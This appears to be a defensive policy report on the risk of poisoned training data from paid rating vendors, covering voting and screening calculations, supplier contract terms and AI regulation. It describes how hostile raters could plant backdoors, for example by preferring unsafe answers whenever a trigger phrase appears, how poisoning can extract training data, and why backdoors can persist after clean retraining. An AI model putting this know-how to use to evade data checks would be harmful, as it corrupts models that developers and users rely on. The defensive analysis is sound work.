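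Attackers can also use poisoned data to steal training data. In *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, Furukawa and Oprea (2026) added 50 poisoned examples to data from many contributors, then tried to make the trained model reproduce what the others had written. In the worst case, the model leaked 3.71 times as much nearly verbatim text as it did without the poison. The best filter they tried scored 0.378 on a scale where 1 means it finds every poisoned example and flags nothing else. A contributor with an ordinary account might therefore obtain material that the platform never showed them.

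### From experiments to paid workers

The researchers planted the poison themselves in all these experiments, so the results do not show whether anyone has deliberately poisoned a model through a paid labour pool. Souly and colleagues say that adversaries could infiltrate the contractors who supply fine-tuning data, but that the practical feasibility of this is "less well studied" than that of poisoning web text. Paid workers did submit a lot of bad data to Scale's Google project, but the spammers apparently wanted money and were not trying to change the model in any particular way. Sabotage is also hard to distinguish from careless work, and a developer that found a case would have little reason to publish it.

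### A worked example of screening and voting

A calculation can help a developer decide whether to screen workers or check their work. Suppose the developer orders 100,000 comparisons between two answers, such as two solutions to a sum, where one is clearly right. One per cent of the workers are hostile and always choose the wrong answer, while the others always choose the right one. Everyone does the same number of comparisons, and the platform assigns them at random.

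If one worker judges each item, hostile workers corrupt 1% of the items, or about 1,000. If three workers judge each item and the majority decides, an attacker needs at least two of the three. With p as the hostile share of workers, the chance of this is

3p²(1 − p) + p³.

For p = 0.01, this is 0.000298, or about 30 items in 100,000. The table also shows the effects of screening out 30% of the hostile workers and of an attacker holding 3% of the accounts.

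| Checks in use | Corrupted items, 1% of accounts hostile | Corrupted items, 3% of accounts hostile |
|---|---|---|
| One worker per item, no screening | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| One worker per item, with screening | 700 | 2,100 |
| Majority of three, no screening | 30 | 265 |
| Majority of three, with screening | 15 | 130 |

Voting helps far more than screening here, although it triples the number of judgments the developer pays for. Screening is still worth adding, because removing 30% of the hostile workers roughly halves the number of bad items that get past the vote. But tripling the attacker's accounts makes that number almost nine times as large, so the trade in contractor accounts threatens voting as well as identity checks. The screening figures for 3% are probably too optimistic, since an attacker who buys accounts from real people also gets their clean records.

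The result depends heavily on random assignment. Suppose the project has 1,000 workers, ten of them hostile, and each worker judges 300 items for the three-way vote. If the ten could choose their items, they could cast two of the three votes on 1,500 items and decide the label on all of them. Without voting, they could corrupt only 1,000 items.

Honest mistakes also weaken the vote. If honest workers are wrong 5% of the time, the majority is wrong on about 725 items without an attack and on about 1,020 when 1% of the workers are hostile. The attackers add nearly 300 bad items instead of 30 because they often need only one honest mistake to win the vote.

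The calculation does not apply to subjective judgments. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) notes that preference data is noisy even without an attack, partly because raters differ systematically. If honest raters are evenly split between two poems about goldfish, one hostile rater on a panel of three decides the result when the other two disagree, which happens half the time, and there is no correct answer to check the result against.

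A vote among raters also checks only the label. If a worker writes the request or the answers too, the hostile material may be in the text, and honest raters will confirm the label because it is correct. The developer needs a separate check on who wrote the text and what it contains.

### Integrity measures in a contract

Governments have published advice on some of the measures a developer could require. In May 2025 the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the FBI and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom jointly issued *AI Data Security* (2025). The guidance is for defence companies, owners of national security systems, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure, according to CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025). It is not binding, but developers can turn its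 advice into contract terms.

The agencies recommend keeping a provenance record in a signed, append-only database, where people can add entries but not change old ones. For vendor data, each entry should contain the worker's account number, the time, the version of the instructions and any later correction. The developer can then trace everything an account produced, including corrections to other people's work.

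They also recommend digital signatures, specifically including for data used to train on human feedback. The original data should be signed, and anyone who revises it should sign the revision. This would expose a vendor administrator who secretly changed a stored choice, unless the administrator controlled the signing keys. To guard against that, the vendor can send the developer a hash of each judgment as the worker submits it. Signatures do not show that a judgment is honest, because a hostile rater's false label would also have a valid signature.

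The guidance also suggests requiring data providers to certify that their systems contain no known compromised data. A vendor that has never checked could truthfully certify this, so the contract should also specify which checks the vendor must perform and require it to share the results.

A contract can also cite a more general standard, NIST's *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024; SP 800-218A). It extends NIST's secure software framework to AI models and, according to NIST, serves both buyers and makers of AI systems. The Printer Working Group (2024) notes in slides of the same title that its scope includes data sourcing. P-SSCRM's *SSDF-AI NIST Secure Software Development Practices for Gen AI version 1.1 (SSDF-AI)* matches the standard's tasks to measures against software supply chain risks, linking four tasks to contract terms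 and one to delivering provenance. A developer would still have to set its own figures for how many items to test, how many to re-label and how much one account may do.

Hidden test items are questions with known answers that look like ordinary work. If 5% of items are tests, a worker who answers everything falsely has less than a 1% chance of getting through 100 items without failing a test, while one who falsifies only two has a 90% chance. Tests therefore catch spam and crude sabotage more reliably than they catch patient attackers, and they catch a backdoor only if they contain its trigger. The developer should write some of the tests itself, keep the answers from the vendor and replace the tests often, because workers discuss tasks with one another.

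In independent re-labelling, people outside the original team label a sample again without seeing the first answers. They should work for the developer or another vendor, and use a separately stored copy of the instructions in case someone has altered the original. If 1,000 of 100,000 items are bad, a random sample of 1,000 will contain about ten bad items. If only 30 are bad, the sample will probably contain none. Random re-labelling is therefore a good way to measure a vendor's general quality but a poor way to find a small attack. The developer can make finding one more likely by sampling more heavily from new accounts and from topics where a false label would do most harm, such as requests for help with weapons.

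For subjective work, the developer can look for patterns across many judgments. A rater who usually agrees with colleagues but always prefers the longer answer on one political topic should be reviewed. The preference may reflect an honest opinion, so the vendor should ask the rater about it before closing the account.

Limiting how many items each account can contribute forces an attacker to control more accounts. The fine-tuning experiments suggest that developers should set the limit as a number of items, since a limit of 1% allows ten times as many bad examples when the dataset is ten times as large. The limit should cover each person's work across the whole dataset, including work through other vendors where the developer can match accounts. However, a stricter limit makes leaks more likely, because the project needs more workers and each of them sees confidential material. With a limit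 of 100 items, a project with 100,000 comparisons needs at least 1,000 workers.

Quarantine means keeping a new delivery apart from the training data until the checks are complete. The agencies say data users should check a dataset for malicious or inaccurate material before taking it in, and sign it at that point. They also advise against storing suspicious data. A developer may still want to keep one isolated copy as evidence, because without it, it will be hard to prove a claim against the vendor or identify other suspect deliveries.

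Finally, the contract needs a procedure for recalling a worker's past output. If the vendor discovers that a worker was hostile or that somebody else was using the worker's account, it should tell the developer within a fixed time and list every item the account was used to write, judge or review. It should also have trusted workers redo those items at its own expense. The developer can delete the bad items before training, but deleting them from the dataset afterwards does not remove their effect on the model.

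The surest remedy then is to retrain from a version of the model saved before the delivery, leaving out the bad items. Further training on clean data costs less but is less certain to work. Souly and colleagues found that it weakened their language-switching backdoor only slowly, and Sanderson and colleagues concluded that clean preference training had deactivated their backdoor without removing it. A developer should therefore keep a saved version from before each large delivery for as long as the vendor might still report a bad account. The contract should also specify who pays for the retraining, which may cost far more than the labels did.

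## OpenAI's supplier terms, clause by clause

OpenAI publishes its security terms for suppliers, so outsiders can check how many of the measures described so far a large developer puts in writing. The terms cover theft and intrusion thoroughly but poisoned data only loosely. They leave limits on a vendor's financial liability to contracts that are mostly secret.

### Which terms bind a data vendor

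OpenAI's *Supplier Security Measures* (version of 23 June 2025) apply to any supplier that provides OpenAI with goods, services or software. The measures are part of the supplier's contract, so a data vendor that ignores them is in breach of contract.

A stricter document, OpenAI's *Professional services security measures* (2026), followed on 26 June 2026. It applies to suppliers that provide professional services to OpenAI or on its behalf, but it is uncertain whether that includes data vendors. Many clauses protect a "Customer", meaning a customer of OpenAI that benefits from the work, and regulate what the supplier does inside that customer's systems. These clauses fit a consultant who installs OpenAI's models at a bank better than they fit a worker who rates text. However, OpenAI's definition of the services ends with the words "other services", which could include rating. OpenAI could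 also attach the document to a particular vendor's contract.

OpenAI seems not to have written these requirements with large rating projects in mind. Everyone on an engagement must pass an in-person identity check at NIST's level 3, or an equivalent that OpenAI approves, which is hardly practical for a large labour pool. If only the general measures apply to raters, OpenAI's public rules are stricter for the consultant at the bank than for a rater who reads an unreleased model's answers.

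The *Supplier Code of Conduct*, which OpenAI (2026) updated on 15 October 2026, clearly applies to all suppliers and their subcontractors, including those further down the chain. One section specifically covers "human data service providers", whose work includes labelling, model evaluation and feedback for training. The Code supplements the supplier's contract, and OpenAI's power to enforce it in court probably depends on the contract's terms. For material or persistent violations, the Code mentions only "appropriate action" consistent with the contract. A vendor is therefore likely to worry most about losing OpenAI's business.

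An older *Supplier Data Processing Addendum* (OpenAI, 2023) sets rules mainly for personal data, but its clauses on breaches cover all information that a supplier receives or collects for OpenAI. The addendum prevails if it conflicts with the rest of the contract.

All four are standard texts. A large vendor can negotiate changes, and OpenAI can add requirements for a sensitive project, but most of the resulting contracts are secret. A requirement missing from the public terms may therefore still appear in a vendor's actual contract.

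### How the two sets of measures differ

| Subject | General measures (2025) | Professional services measures (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Verification, with no set method or level | NIST level 3 or an equivalent that OpenAI approves |
| Background screening | Required where local law permits, with no list of searches | Work and education history, sanctions and export lists, and criminal searches wherever the person lived or worked in the past seven years, as far as the law permits |
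| Incident notice | Within 48 hours of becoming aware | Within 24 hours of becoming aware |
| Staffing list | A current list of people with access to systems | A full plan 15 days before work starts, with changes reported within 24 hours |
| Personal devices | No express ban, but the vendor must centrally manage hardware that processes OpenAI's data | Banned unless OpenAI approves in writing |
| Work for rival labs | No restriction | No similar work for another AI lab at the same time without written approval |
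| Subcontractors | The vendor assesses them and requires equally strict safeguards | The same, and OpenAI must approve each one in writing before it gets access |
| Repair of security flaws | For online services, 60 days for critical and high-severity flaws, or an explanation of the remaining risk | 15 days for critical flaws, 30 for high and 90 for moderate |
| Attestations | An independent audit at least once a year | "Periodic" independent assessments |
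| Audit right | Records and premises, on reasonable notice, until a year after the contract ends | The same, during business hours |
| Known gaps | No express duty to report them | The vendor reports them without delay, and OpenAI approves the repair plan |

The general measures mostly set goals and let the vendor decide how to reach them. A vendor must verify its workers' identities, for instance, but OpenAI does not specify how often, so one check at sign-up may be enough. Where local law forbids a criminal record check, the vendor can skip it without offering a substitute such as references.

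OpenAI can fill some of these gaps itself by running ad hoc security checks on a vendor's workers and extra screening of remote workers. The vendor must promptly supply the information OpenAI needs for these checks, so a data vendor that normally identifies its raters to customers only by number would have to reveal their names.

The restriction on working for rival labs would probably change rating work more than any other clause. It applies to individual workers, so a vendor could still serve Anthropic with different people. But a rater who gave up other labs' projects would lose income whenever OpenAI's project paused, so the vendor might have to pay for exclusivity. The vendor could enforce the rule only against work it knew about.

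Some clauses make little sense for people who work at home. The general measures require physical security at every location where somebody may access OpenAI's data. The vendor must log and escort all visitors and run video surveillance around the clock. A vendor with home workers therefore needs either a written exception or a different set of rules, such as a remote desktop that blocks downloads and a ban on working in public places. The newer measures require video surveillance only where it suits the building and the risk, and add rules on clear desks and screens.

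OpenAI's general measures already include several terms that would have limited the damage at Mercor. A vendor must keep OpenAI's data logically separate from other customers' data, use multi-factor authentication and review access rights at least every three months. Scale would have broken the rules on approving access if it had put OpenAI's instructions in documents that anyone with the link could open.

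Neither set of measures requires a vendor to specify exact versions of outside software or to wait before installing a new release. OpenAI requires automated scans for vulnerabilities in the outside code a supplier's product depends on. Such scans mostly look for known weaknesses, so they would probably have missed the malicious versions of LiteLLM in the first hour.

### The Code's rules on data integrity

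The Code comes closest to addressing poisoned data. OpenAI requires suppliers to keep records "sufficient to establish provenance" of the data, evaluations and synthetic material they deliver, and to have controls that preserve integrity, traceability and accuracy. Suppliers must also tell OpenAI about significant quality limitations and gaps in the provenance records.

These duties are broad and don't specify what a provenance record must contain. A vendor that recorded only the project and country, not the account behind each judgment, could argue that its records were enough because they show where the data came from. The Code also sets no minimum number of hidden test items or second opinions, and requires only that controls be proportionate to the material.

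The rule against dishonesty bars suppliers from falsifying, manipulating, mislabelling or concealing material information about certain subjects, including the data's origin, human involvement and "safety-relevant defects". A vendor that sells chatbot answers as human writing clearly breaks this rule. A rater who deliberately picks the worse of two poems has mislabelled the data in the ordinary sense, but has not obviously given false information about its origin. The same clause requires suppliers to preserve integrity in datasets, which covers the rater's false choice better. But that duty falls on the vendor, which may not know that the rater lied. The breach is much clearer if the vendor finds out and hides it.

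Another clause would help with careless work by requiring suppliers to disclose, and get approval for, AI tools that process or generate OpenAI's data or the work they deliver. The Brazilian workers who used ChatGPT to classify content for Meta would have broken such a rule if nobody had approved it. A vendor can easily write the rule into workers' instructions, but if it demands very fast work, it gives them a strong reason to ignore the rule.

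### Where worker protections and security conflict

The Code also limits some methods vendors use to catch impostors and careless raters. Its section on human data providers requires surveillance, quotas and automated quality checks to be lawful, disclosed, proportionate and consistent with workers' dignity. Vendors may collect monitoring data only for legitimate purposes and must explain how they use it.

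OpenAI's security measures require continuous monitoring of networks, services and privileged activity, such as an administrator's exports, but not close surveillance of ordinary raters. A vendor that records every rater's keystrokes therefore cannot claim that these public terms require this. Repeated face scans are harder to judge, because they may be the only way to detect that somebody else is using a verified account. The Code does not settle whether the checks that noyb has challenged at Scale are proportionate. A reasonable reading would allow repeat scans on a project with an unreleased model, but not keystroke recording for labelling street signs.

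Record-keeping creates a similar conflict. The Code requires extra protection for biometric data and identity documents, but it also lets OpenAI request records of every worker, including contract terms, age and employment dates. The professional services measures require evidence of completed screening and set a default retention period of seven years for confidential data, which includes staffing information. A vendor that kept passport scans and recorded interviews for that long would build up the kind of archive that Mercor's attackers claimed to have stolen. A brief record of each check should normally be enough evidence.

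The secrecy of rating projects weakens another protection. Suppliers must give remote and platform workers a way to raise concerns, and must not discourage anyone from reporting directly to OpenAI. Katya never learned who Mercor's client was. A worker in her position on an OpenAI project would not know that she could use OpenAI's reporting line. The vendor could solve this by naming the client, which would make the project less confidential, or by forwarding reports to the client without telling the worker its name.

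Reports from workers could help security, since workers may be the first to hear that someone is selling accounts or sharing answers. The Code forbids retaliation against those who report in good faith, and a confidentiality agreement should make an exception for such reports.

Both sets of security measures also exclude workers by location. Vendors may not use people in comprehensively sanctioned territories, in countries under the US State Department's highest travel warning, or in regions with active armed conflict. Sanctions law explains the first exclusion. The travel warning is a weaker reason to exclude workers, because it concerns the danger to American visitors, not the honesty of local workers. The rule applies to location, not nationality, but most of the people it excludes will be nationals of the countries concerned. Some may try to borrow an account, as workers shut out of Outlier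 have done.

OpenAI's Code also requires "equal pay for equal work and qualification", which could reduce the demand for borrowed accounts. If that applied across borders, a worker in Kenya would have less reason to rent a Canadian's account. But the Code doesn't specify which workers to compare, and vendors such as Scale openly set rates by location. OpenAI may have meant only that a vendor should not underpay women or minorities within the same workforce.

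Vendors must also not use quality controls to withhold pay they legally owe. If a vendor catches a rater submitting false labels, it can close their account but may still have to pay for some of the work. This makes spam slightly more profitable but protects honest workers whom an automated check has wrongly flagged.

### Four events at a vendor

The table applies OpenAI's definitions to four hypothetical events and gives the most likely answers for a data vendor bound by the general measures, the Code and the data processing addendum.

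| Event | Is it a security incident? | Whom must the vendor tell? | What may OpenAI inspect? | Who pays OpenAI's costs? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A thief uses a vendor manager's password | Yes, if the thief may have reached OpenAI's data | OpenAI, within 48 hours | Logs, investigation reports and premises | The vendor pays some costs if its own breach of the measures caused the incident |
| A verified rater sells an account | Probably | OpenAI, within 48 hours | Logs, worker records and the user's identity | Uncertain, because the vendor may have followed the rules |
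| An authorised rater submits poisoned labels | Doubtful | OpenAI, but with no clear deadline | Provenance records and logs | Probably OpenAI, unless the contract provides otherwise |
| Attackers breach a sub-subcontractor | Yes, if it held OpenAI's data | Each company tells the one above it, and the vendor tells OpenAI | The vendor's records and premises, but not clearly the sub-subcontractor's | The vendor is liable, up to any limit in the contract |

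OpenAI's general measures define a security incident as an actual or suspected event that involves, among other things, unauthorised access to OpenAI's data. If a thief uses a stolen password to open an OpenAI project, the vendor must report it. If the thief reaches only a staff calendar, the vendor could argue that it owes no notice. Under the professional services measures, the vendor must report unauthorised access to any system used for the work.

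The 48 hours begin when the vendor becomes aware of the incident, and the clause sets no time limit for detecting one. A vendor that discovered on 31 March that the 24 March attack on LiteLLM had exposed OpenAI's data could still meet the deadline by reporting it on 2 April.

The addendum lets OpenAI request copies of relevant reports from the vendor's investigation. The vendor must also conduct its own audit of the cause and send OpenAI a written report with plans for repairs. The addendum does not address legal privilege, which the vendor may claim to try to withhold a report that its lawyers commissioned.

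The addendum also forbids the vendor to tell anyone other than OpenAI about a breach without OpenAI's written consent, except in legally required reports to the police. The vendor may tell another customer whose own information was involved, but must not identify OpenAI. After a breach at a shared vendor, rival developers could therefore each receive a partial account and have trouble working out that the same mistake affected all of them.

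Someone who buys another person's account reads OpenAI's prompts without permission, which fits the definition of unauthorised access. It is less clear whether the vendor has broken its own duties, because it verified the original account holder and the general measures do not require it to repeat the check.

OpenAI could reply that the buyer is now one of the vendor's personnel, because it defines personnel as everyone who performs any part of the work. The vendor has neither screened the buyer nor obtained a confidentiality agreement from them. A vendor would answer that it cannot screen workers it does not know about. A contract could avoid this argument by making the vendor responsible for anyone who uses an account it issued.

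The word "suspected" is also impractical, because a vendor that reported every suspicious log-in within 48 hours would be sending OpenAI notices constantly. Outlier, for example, has blocked large numbers of accounts. The parties would do better to agree on a threshold, such as immediate notice for any account used to view an unreleased model and a weekly list for the rest.

Suppose a rater with a verified identity deliberately prefers unsafe answers whenever a certain phrase appears. Under the general measures, a disruption to the integrity of OpenAI's data is a security incident. That data includes information a supplier collects on OpenAI's behalf, which probably covers raters' choices. OpenAI could therefore argue that false choices damage the dataset's integrity.

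The vendor has a good counter-argument. In security work, integrity usually means that nobody has improperly changed or destroyed the data. This rater had permission to submit the choices, and nobody changed them afterwards. On that reading, the vendor has delivered poor work, which may breach a quality clause but does not trigger the 48-hour deadline. In the newer measures, OpenAI defines confidential data to include what the supplier generates, which removes one doubt. But the measures still refer to unauthorised alteration and compromise, so the vendor's main argument remains.

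The Code's duty to report significant quality limitations would apply in either case, but it sets no deadline, and a vendor could spend weeks deciding whether one bad rater among thousands was significant. A better definition would expressly include deliberately false work by an authorised person and work by anyone other than the verified account holder.

Suppose the vendor hires a recruitment company in another country, which stores project files with a hosting company, and attackers breach the host. The general measures cover incidents in the systems of the vendor's "subprocessors", which the addendum defines broadly enough to include a company several steps down the chain.

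If every contract in the chain copies the 48-hour rule, OpenAI could wait up to six days for notice even if everyone meets the deadline. The host has 48 hours to tell the recruiter, which has 48 hours to tell the vendor, which has 48 hours to tell OpenAI. With the 24-hour rule, OpenAI could wait up to three days. A contract can shorten the wait by requiring every subcontractor that holds OpenAI's data to notify OpenAI directly, though that would reveal the client's name to the whole chain.

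OpenAI has the right to inspect the vendor's records and facilities. The vendor must impose equally strict "security safeguards" on its subcontractors, but it's unclear whether these include letting OpenAI audit them. Even if a subcontractor promised the vendor an audit, OpenAI could not ordinarily enforce their contract.

The terms are clearer about responsibility than about inspection. Under the addendum, the vendor is as liable for what its subprocessors do with OpenAI's data as for its own actions. The vendor would then have to recover any money it paid out from the recruiter, and the recruiter from the host. The vendor must also give OpenAI 30 days' notice of new subprocessors, and OpenAI has a right to object to them. Under the Code, using an unauthorised subprocessor is a reportable incident even if nothing has gone wrong.

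### Limits on payment, inspection and repair

The general measures require the vendor to reimburse OpenAI only when the vendor's breach of the measures caused the incident. If the vendor had every required control in place and a thief still got in, OpenAI bears its own costs unless another part of the contract covers them. The professional services measures omit the breach condition and refer only to reasonable remediation costs that an incident causes.

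The costs OpenAI lists, such as notices to the people affected, call centres and credit monitoring, are mainly those of a personal data leak. A rival that reads the grading instructions for an unreleased model may cause a much larger loss, even if OpenAI does not have to notify anyone. The list covers neither that loss nor the cost of discarding data and retraining a model, which poisoned labels may make necessary. The general measures allow the parties to agree on other remedial actions, but a vendor has little reason to agree to an expensive one after an incident.

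Both sets of measures make reimbursement subject to limits on liability elsewhere in the contract. Commercial contracts often limit a supplier's total liability to the fees paid over some period, sometimes with a higher limit for data breaches, and exclude indirect losses such as lost profits. Suppose a vendor earns $5 million a year from OpenAI and its contract limits liability to one year's fees. If poisoned data forced OpenAI to spend $30 million on retraining, OpenAI could recover at most $5 million, or nothing if the contract excluded retraining as an indirect loss.

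Removing the limit might not help, because a small vendor could go bankrupt before paying $30 million. OpenAI could require insurance instead, but none of the four public texts requires insurance against security breaches, and a policy might exclude deliberate acts by the vendor's own workers. For the most sensitive work, it is therefore more realistic to prevent a loss than to recover the money afterward.

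"Reasonable notice" of an inspection gives a vendor time to close unused accounts or complete missing records, though the vendor can't easily invent a year of consistent logs. The addendum requires ten business days' written notice for its audits, but waives this if OpenAI reasonably believes that a data breach has occurred. It would be useful to extend the waiver expressly to suspected poisoning and account sales.

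OpenAI may request audit logs under the general measures without the notice that an inspection requires, and it can check individual workers without a visit. These rights are probably more useful than visiting the vendor's office, because most raters have never been there. For example, OpenAI could pick 50 accounts at random, ask for their log-in records and arrange live identity checks the same day.

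The professional services measures depend partly on vendors reporting their own failings. A vendor that discovers a gap must tell OpenAI without delay and submit a repair plan for approval. This is useful when the vendor is honest and wants a long relationship, but a vendor that reports a gap is sure to face extra work, while one that stays silent faces a penalty only if somebody finds out. A contract could encourage reporting by reducing the penalty for gaps reported early and raising it for gaps the vendor knew about and concealed.

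The most serious omission for training data is a clear duty to trace and replace tainted work. The Code requires suppliers to keep provenance records and cooperate on "reasonable remediation steps" on an agreed timeline. It does not require a vendor to recall a bad account's past work or pay to replace it. OpenAI may well require both in its contracts with data vendors. If it relies on the public terms alone, it would have to negotiate these steps after discovering the problem, when it may already have trained a model on the data.

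Time limits could make tracing even harder. OpenAI's inspection rights under both sets of measures end a year after the contract does. By then the vendor may also have deleted the project data, because OpenAI can choose to have it deleted instead of returned. A developer that may need to investigate an account three years later should therefore collect the provenance records with each delivery and keep them itself.

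### Microsoft's terms and the vendors' own contracts

Microsoft's system for suppliers is more elaborate and relies on yearly compliance checks. According to its *SSPA* page, the programme covers all suppliers that handle personal data or Microsoft's confidential data, or that use AI systems in their work for the company. A new supplier cannot start until it has completed the first round of checks.

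Under Microsoft's *Supplier Security & Privacy Assurance (SSPA) Program Guide* (2026), a supplier first chooses a profile of the data it wants to handle, and must then declare every year that it complies with the requirements for that profile. Microsoft marks each supplier green or red, and its purchasing software blocks new engagements with red suppliers. This sanction is quicker than a lawsuit, and OpenAI's public terms provide for nothing similar.

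The guide treats the use of subcontractors, including freelancers, as a high risk. A typical data vendor that processes Microsoft's confidential data on its own systems therefore needs independent proof of compliance as well as its own declaration. It can hire an assessor or, if it handles no personal data, submit an ISO 27001 certificate. If all the work takes place inside Microsoft's or a customer's network, the declaration alone is normally enough. Working there reduces the risk of theft from the vendor's servers, but a rater can submit false labels just as easily.

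Microsoft's *SSPA Independent Assessment Report Template (v12 DPR)* (2026) instructs assessors to check the accuracy of the supplier's declaration, not to decide which requirements apply. The supplier must correct any failure before it submits the assessor's letter, so Microsoft may see only a letter that reports no failures. OpenAI's professional services measures, by contrast, require the supplier to disclose the fault.

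The template lists 63 requirements, including identity verification in hiring, notice of changes in subcontractors and data integrity. It gives only a heading for each, so it is unclear whether "data integrity" covers false labels. Some of the requirements are recent. Schellman's *Microsoft DPR v11* (2025), a guide by a firm that does these assessments, reports that Microsoft added background checks for staff in April 2025. For the 2026 version, Schellman lists a new requirement to divide networks into segments, which makes it harder for an intruder to move between systems. Microsoft also dropped a rule requiring suppliers to test their AI systems with simulated attacks before release.

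A supplier's contract can override Microsoft's public requirements too. The October 2024 version took priority over the contract unless the supplier could identify a provision that replaced the requirements (Microsoft, 2024). A vendor with enough bargaining power could therefore have different terms that outsiders never see.

Anthropic's public *Data Processing Addendum* covers how Anthropic handles its customers' data, so it does not show what Anthropic requires from the companies that supply its raters.

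The vendor has to pass the developer's terms on to workers through its own agreements with them. OpenAI requires vendors to bind workers to confidentiality, but it does not ask for a right to enforce those promises itself. Outlier's ban on saving project materials to personal devices is easy to follow. Duties about provenance, subcontractors or incident notice are harder to pass on, because an individual rater controls none of them. A useful worker agreement would translate the developer's terms into a few specific rules. It would require workers to do the tasks themselves, use only approved AI tools, and report a lost password or an offer to buy their account the same day. The vendor should also promise not to punish a worker for an honest report, since a rater who expects to lose the account will probably keep quiet.

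## AI-specific rules in the European Union, US states and China

The European Union, several US states and China have AI rules that could fill some of the gaps in developers' contracts with vendors. The European and US rules bind developers and focus on model weights, so developers largely decide for themselves what to require of data vendors. China has detailed requirements for the people who label data, though their main purpose is to control what models produce.

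| Rule | What it mainly protects | Whom it binds | Duties about vendors or data workers | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | The most advanced models and their physical infrastructure | Companies that provide those models | None specifically | The European Commission's AI Office |
| EU Code of Practice, safety and security chapter | Unreleased weights | Providers that sign it | Background checks on contractors who could reach the weights, and a check of training data for tampering | The AI Office |
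| California's SB 53 | Unreleased weights | Large developers | None specifically | The state attorney general |
| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same as in California | Large developers | None specifically | A new state office and the attorney general |
| China's Interim Measures on generative AI | Lawful content and accurate labels | Companies that offer generative AI to the public | Annotation rules, training and sample checks | The Cyberspace Administration of China and other agencies |
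| China's GB/T 45674-2025 | Annotation work | Nobody directly, as it is a recommended standard | Secure platforms, clear rules, qualified staff and checks on results | Regulators or customers that choose to use it |

### Article 55 of the EU's AI Act

The AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, meaning the companies that develop these models and put them on the EU market. Under the definition that the Future of Life Institute reproduces with the Act's text, systemic risk comes from the capabilities of the most advanced models and could seriously affect public health, safety or society as a whole. The Act presumes that a model carries such risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. The chairs who led the drafting of the accompanying Code of Practice say in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* that they assumed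 only about 5 to 15 companies would be subject to these duties.

According to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55*, these providers must assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, and ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. The article does not mention data vendors or raters, but the Commission could argue that it covers some of their work. Providers must assess risks that stem from a model's development, and a backdoor planted through a vendor's data is one. Recital 115, one of the explanatory passages that precede the Act's articles, also suggests securing data sets, weights, algorithms and servers. Courts use recitals to interpret the law, but a recital doesn't create a duty by itself.

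The European Commission's Recital 114 calls for providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks continuously. If that includes risks from vendors, checking a vendor once before signing the contract would not be enough.

The Act is more explicit about data in its rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those employers use to sort job applications. Article 10 covers labelling, Article 15 requires measures against data poisoning where appropriate, and Article 25 requires a written agreement between the maker of such a system and the suppliers of its tools, services and components. The EU has postponed these rules to December 2027, and to August 2028 for systems built into regulated products, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The rules apply only to particular uses, so a developer training a general chatbot doesn't have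 to follow them for that work.

### The Code's wording on contractors and tampered data

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) turns Article 55 into more specific commitments. It requires each signatory to set a security goal that names the attackers it intends to withstand, including insiders and non-state outsiders. A signatory may replace a security measure listed in an appendix with another that achieves the same objective, but must justify the change in its report to the AI Office.

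Appendix 4.4 of the Code, on insider threats, requires signatories to check the backgrounds of employees and contractors who have, or could plausibly get, "read or write access" to unreleased weights, and of people who can reach the systems that control this access. A rater who compares poems has no such access, so the Code does not require a check on her. Write access normally means permission to alter a stored file, and it would be a stretch to apply the phrase to every rater just because training on their choices changes the weights.

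The clause may cover some vendor staff. An engineer at a testing firm might connect to the machine that holds an unreleased model, and an administrator at a company like Fireworks might be able to open customers' stored weights. It is unclear whether "contractors" means only individuals the developer hires or also its suppliers' employees. The stated objective is to stop insiders from gaining "work-related access with the Signatory", which fits the first reading better. A developer could reasonably check both groups, since an engineer with access to the weights can copy them regardless of who employs her.

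The same appendix requires training in recognising and reporting insider threats, and another requires periodic tests of staff integrity. Signatories must also restrict the sharing of accounts and devices. This rule is meant to keep intruders out of the developer's own network, but a developer could copy it into its vendor contracts, because people already rent and sell accounts on platforms such as Outlier.

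The most important clause for data vendors, at the end of Appendix 4.4, requires signatories to reduce the risk of sabotage by "checking training data for indications of tampering". It applies to data from any supplier, whether or not the supplier's staff can access the weights. It sets no minimum number of test items, second opinions or re-labelled samples. A developer might therefore consider an automated scan of each delivery sufficient, even though Clarke and colleagues found that testing poisoned data on its own can miss a backdoor.

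The word "tampering", like "integrity" in OpenAI's supplier terms, may not cover a false label from an authorised rater. Excluding such labels is harder to defend here because the clause is explicitly about sabotage, and a deliberately false label is plainly sabotage. The Code mentions data poisoning by name elsewhere, but only as something to look for in one of eight suggested methods of gathering information about risks, and the developer can choose other methods from the list.

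None of the security commitment applies to a model that is less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download, and the commitment ends once a developer publishes its own model's weights. These exceptions make sense for theft, because nobody needs to steal what they can download, but less sense for poisoning, because a backdoor in a published model reaches everyone who builds on it.

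The Code's reporting rule is also poorly suited to breaches at vendors. Signatories must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that their model was directly or indirectly involved. If hackers stole a developer's grading instructions from a vendor such as Mercor, the developer would probably not have to report it, because its model was not involved in the theft. The Code encourages cooperation with licensees and with companies that modify a model or build products on it, but its list of partners omits data vendors.

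### Signing the Code, and the Commission's powers

Signing the Code is voluntary. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that the Code is an adequate way to show compliance with the Act, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. In April 2026 the signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI had signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta was not listed. Meta must still obey Article 55 for any of its models that the article covers, but it has to prove compliance another way.

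According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission focuses on monitoring adherence to the Code for companies that adhere to it. Because the clause on tampering is vague, a signatory that performs some check on its data therefore has little reason to expect the Commission to ask how its vendors work. However, Samwald and colleagues note that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act, so the Commission could still ask.

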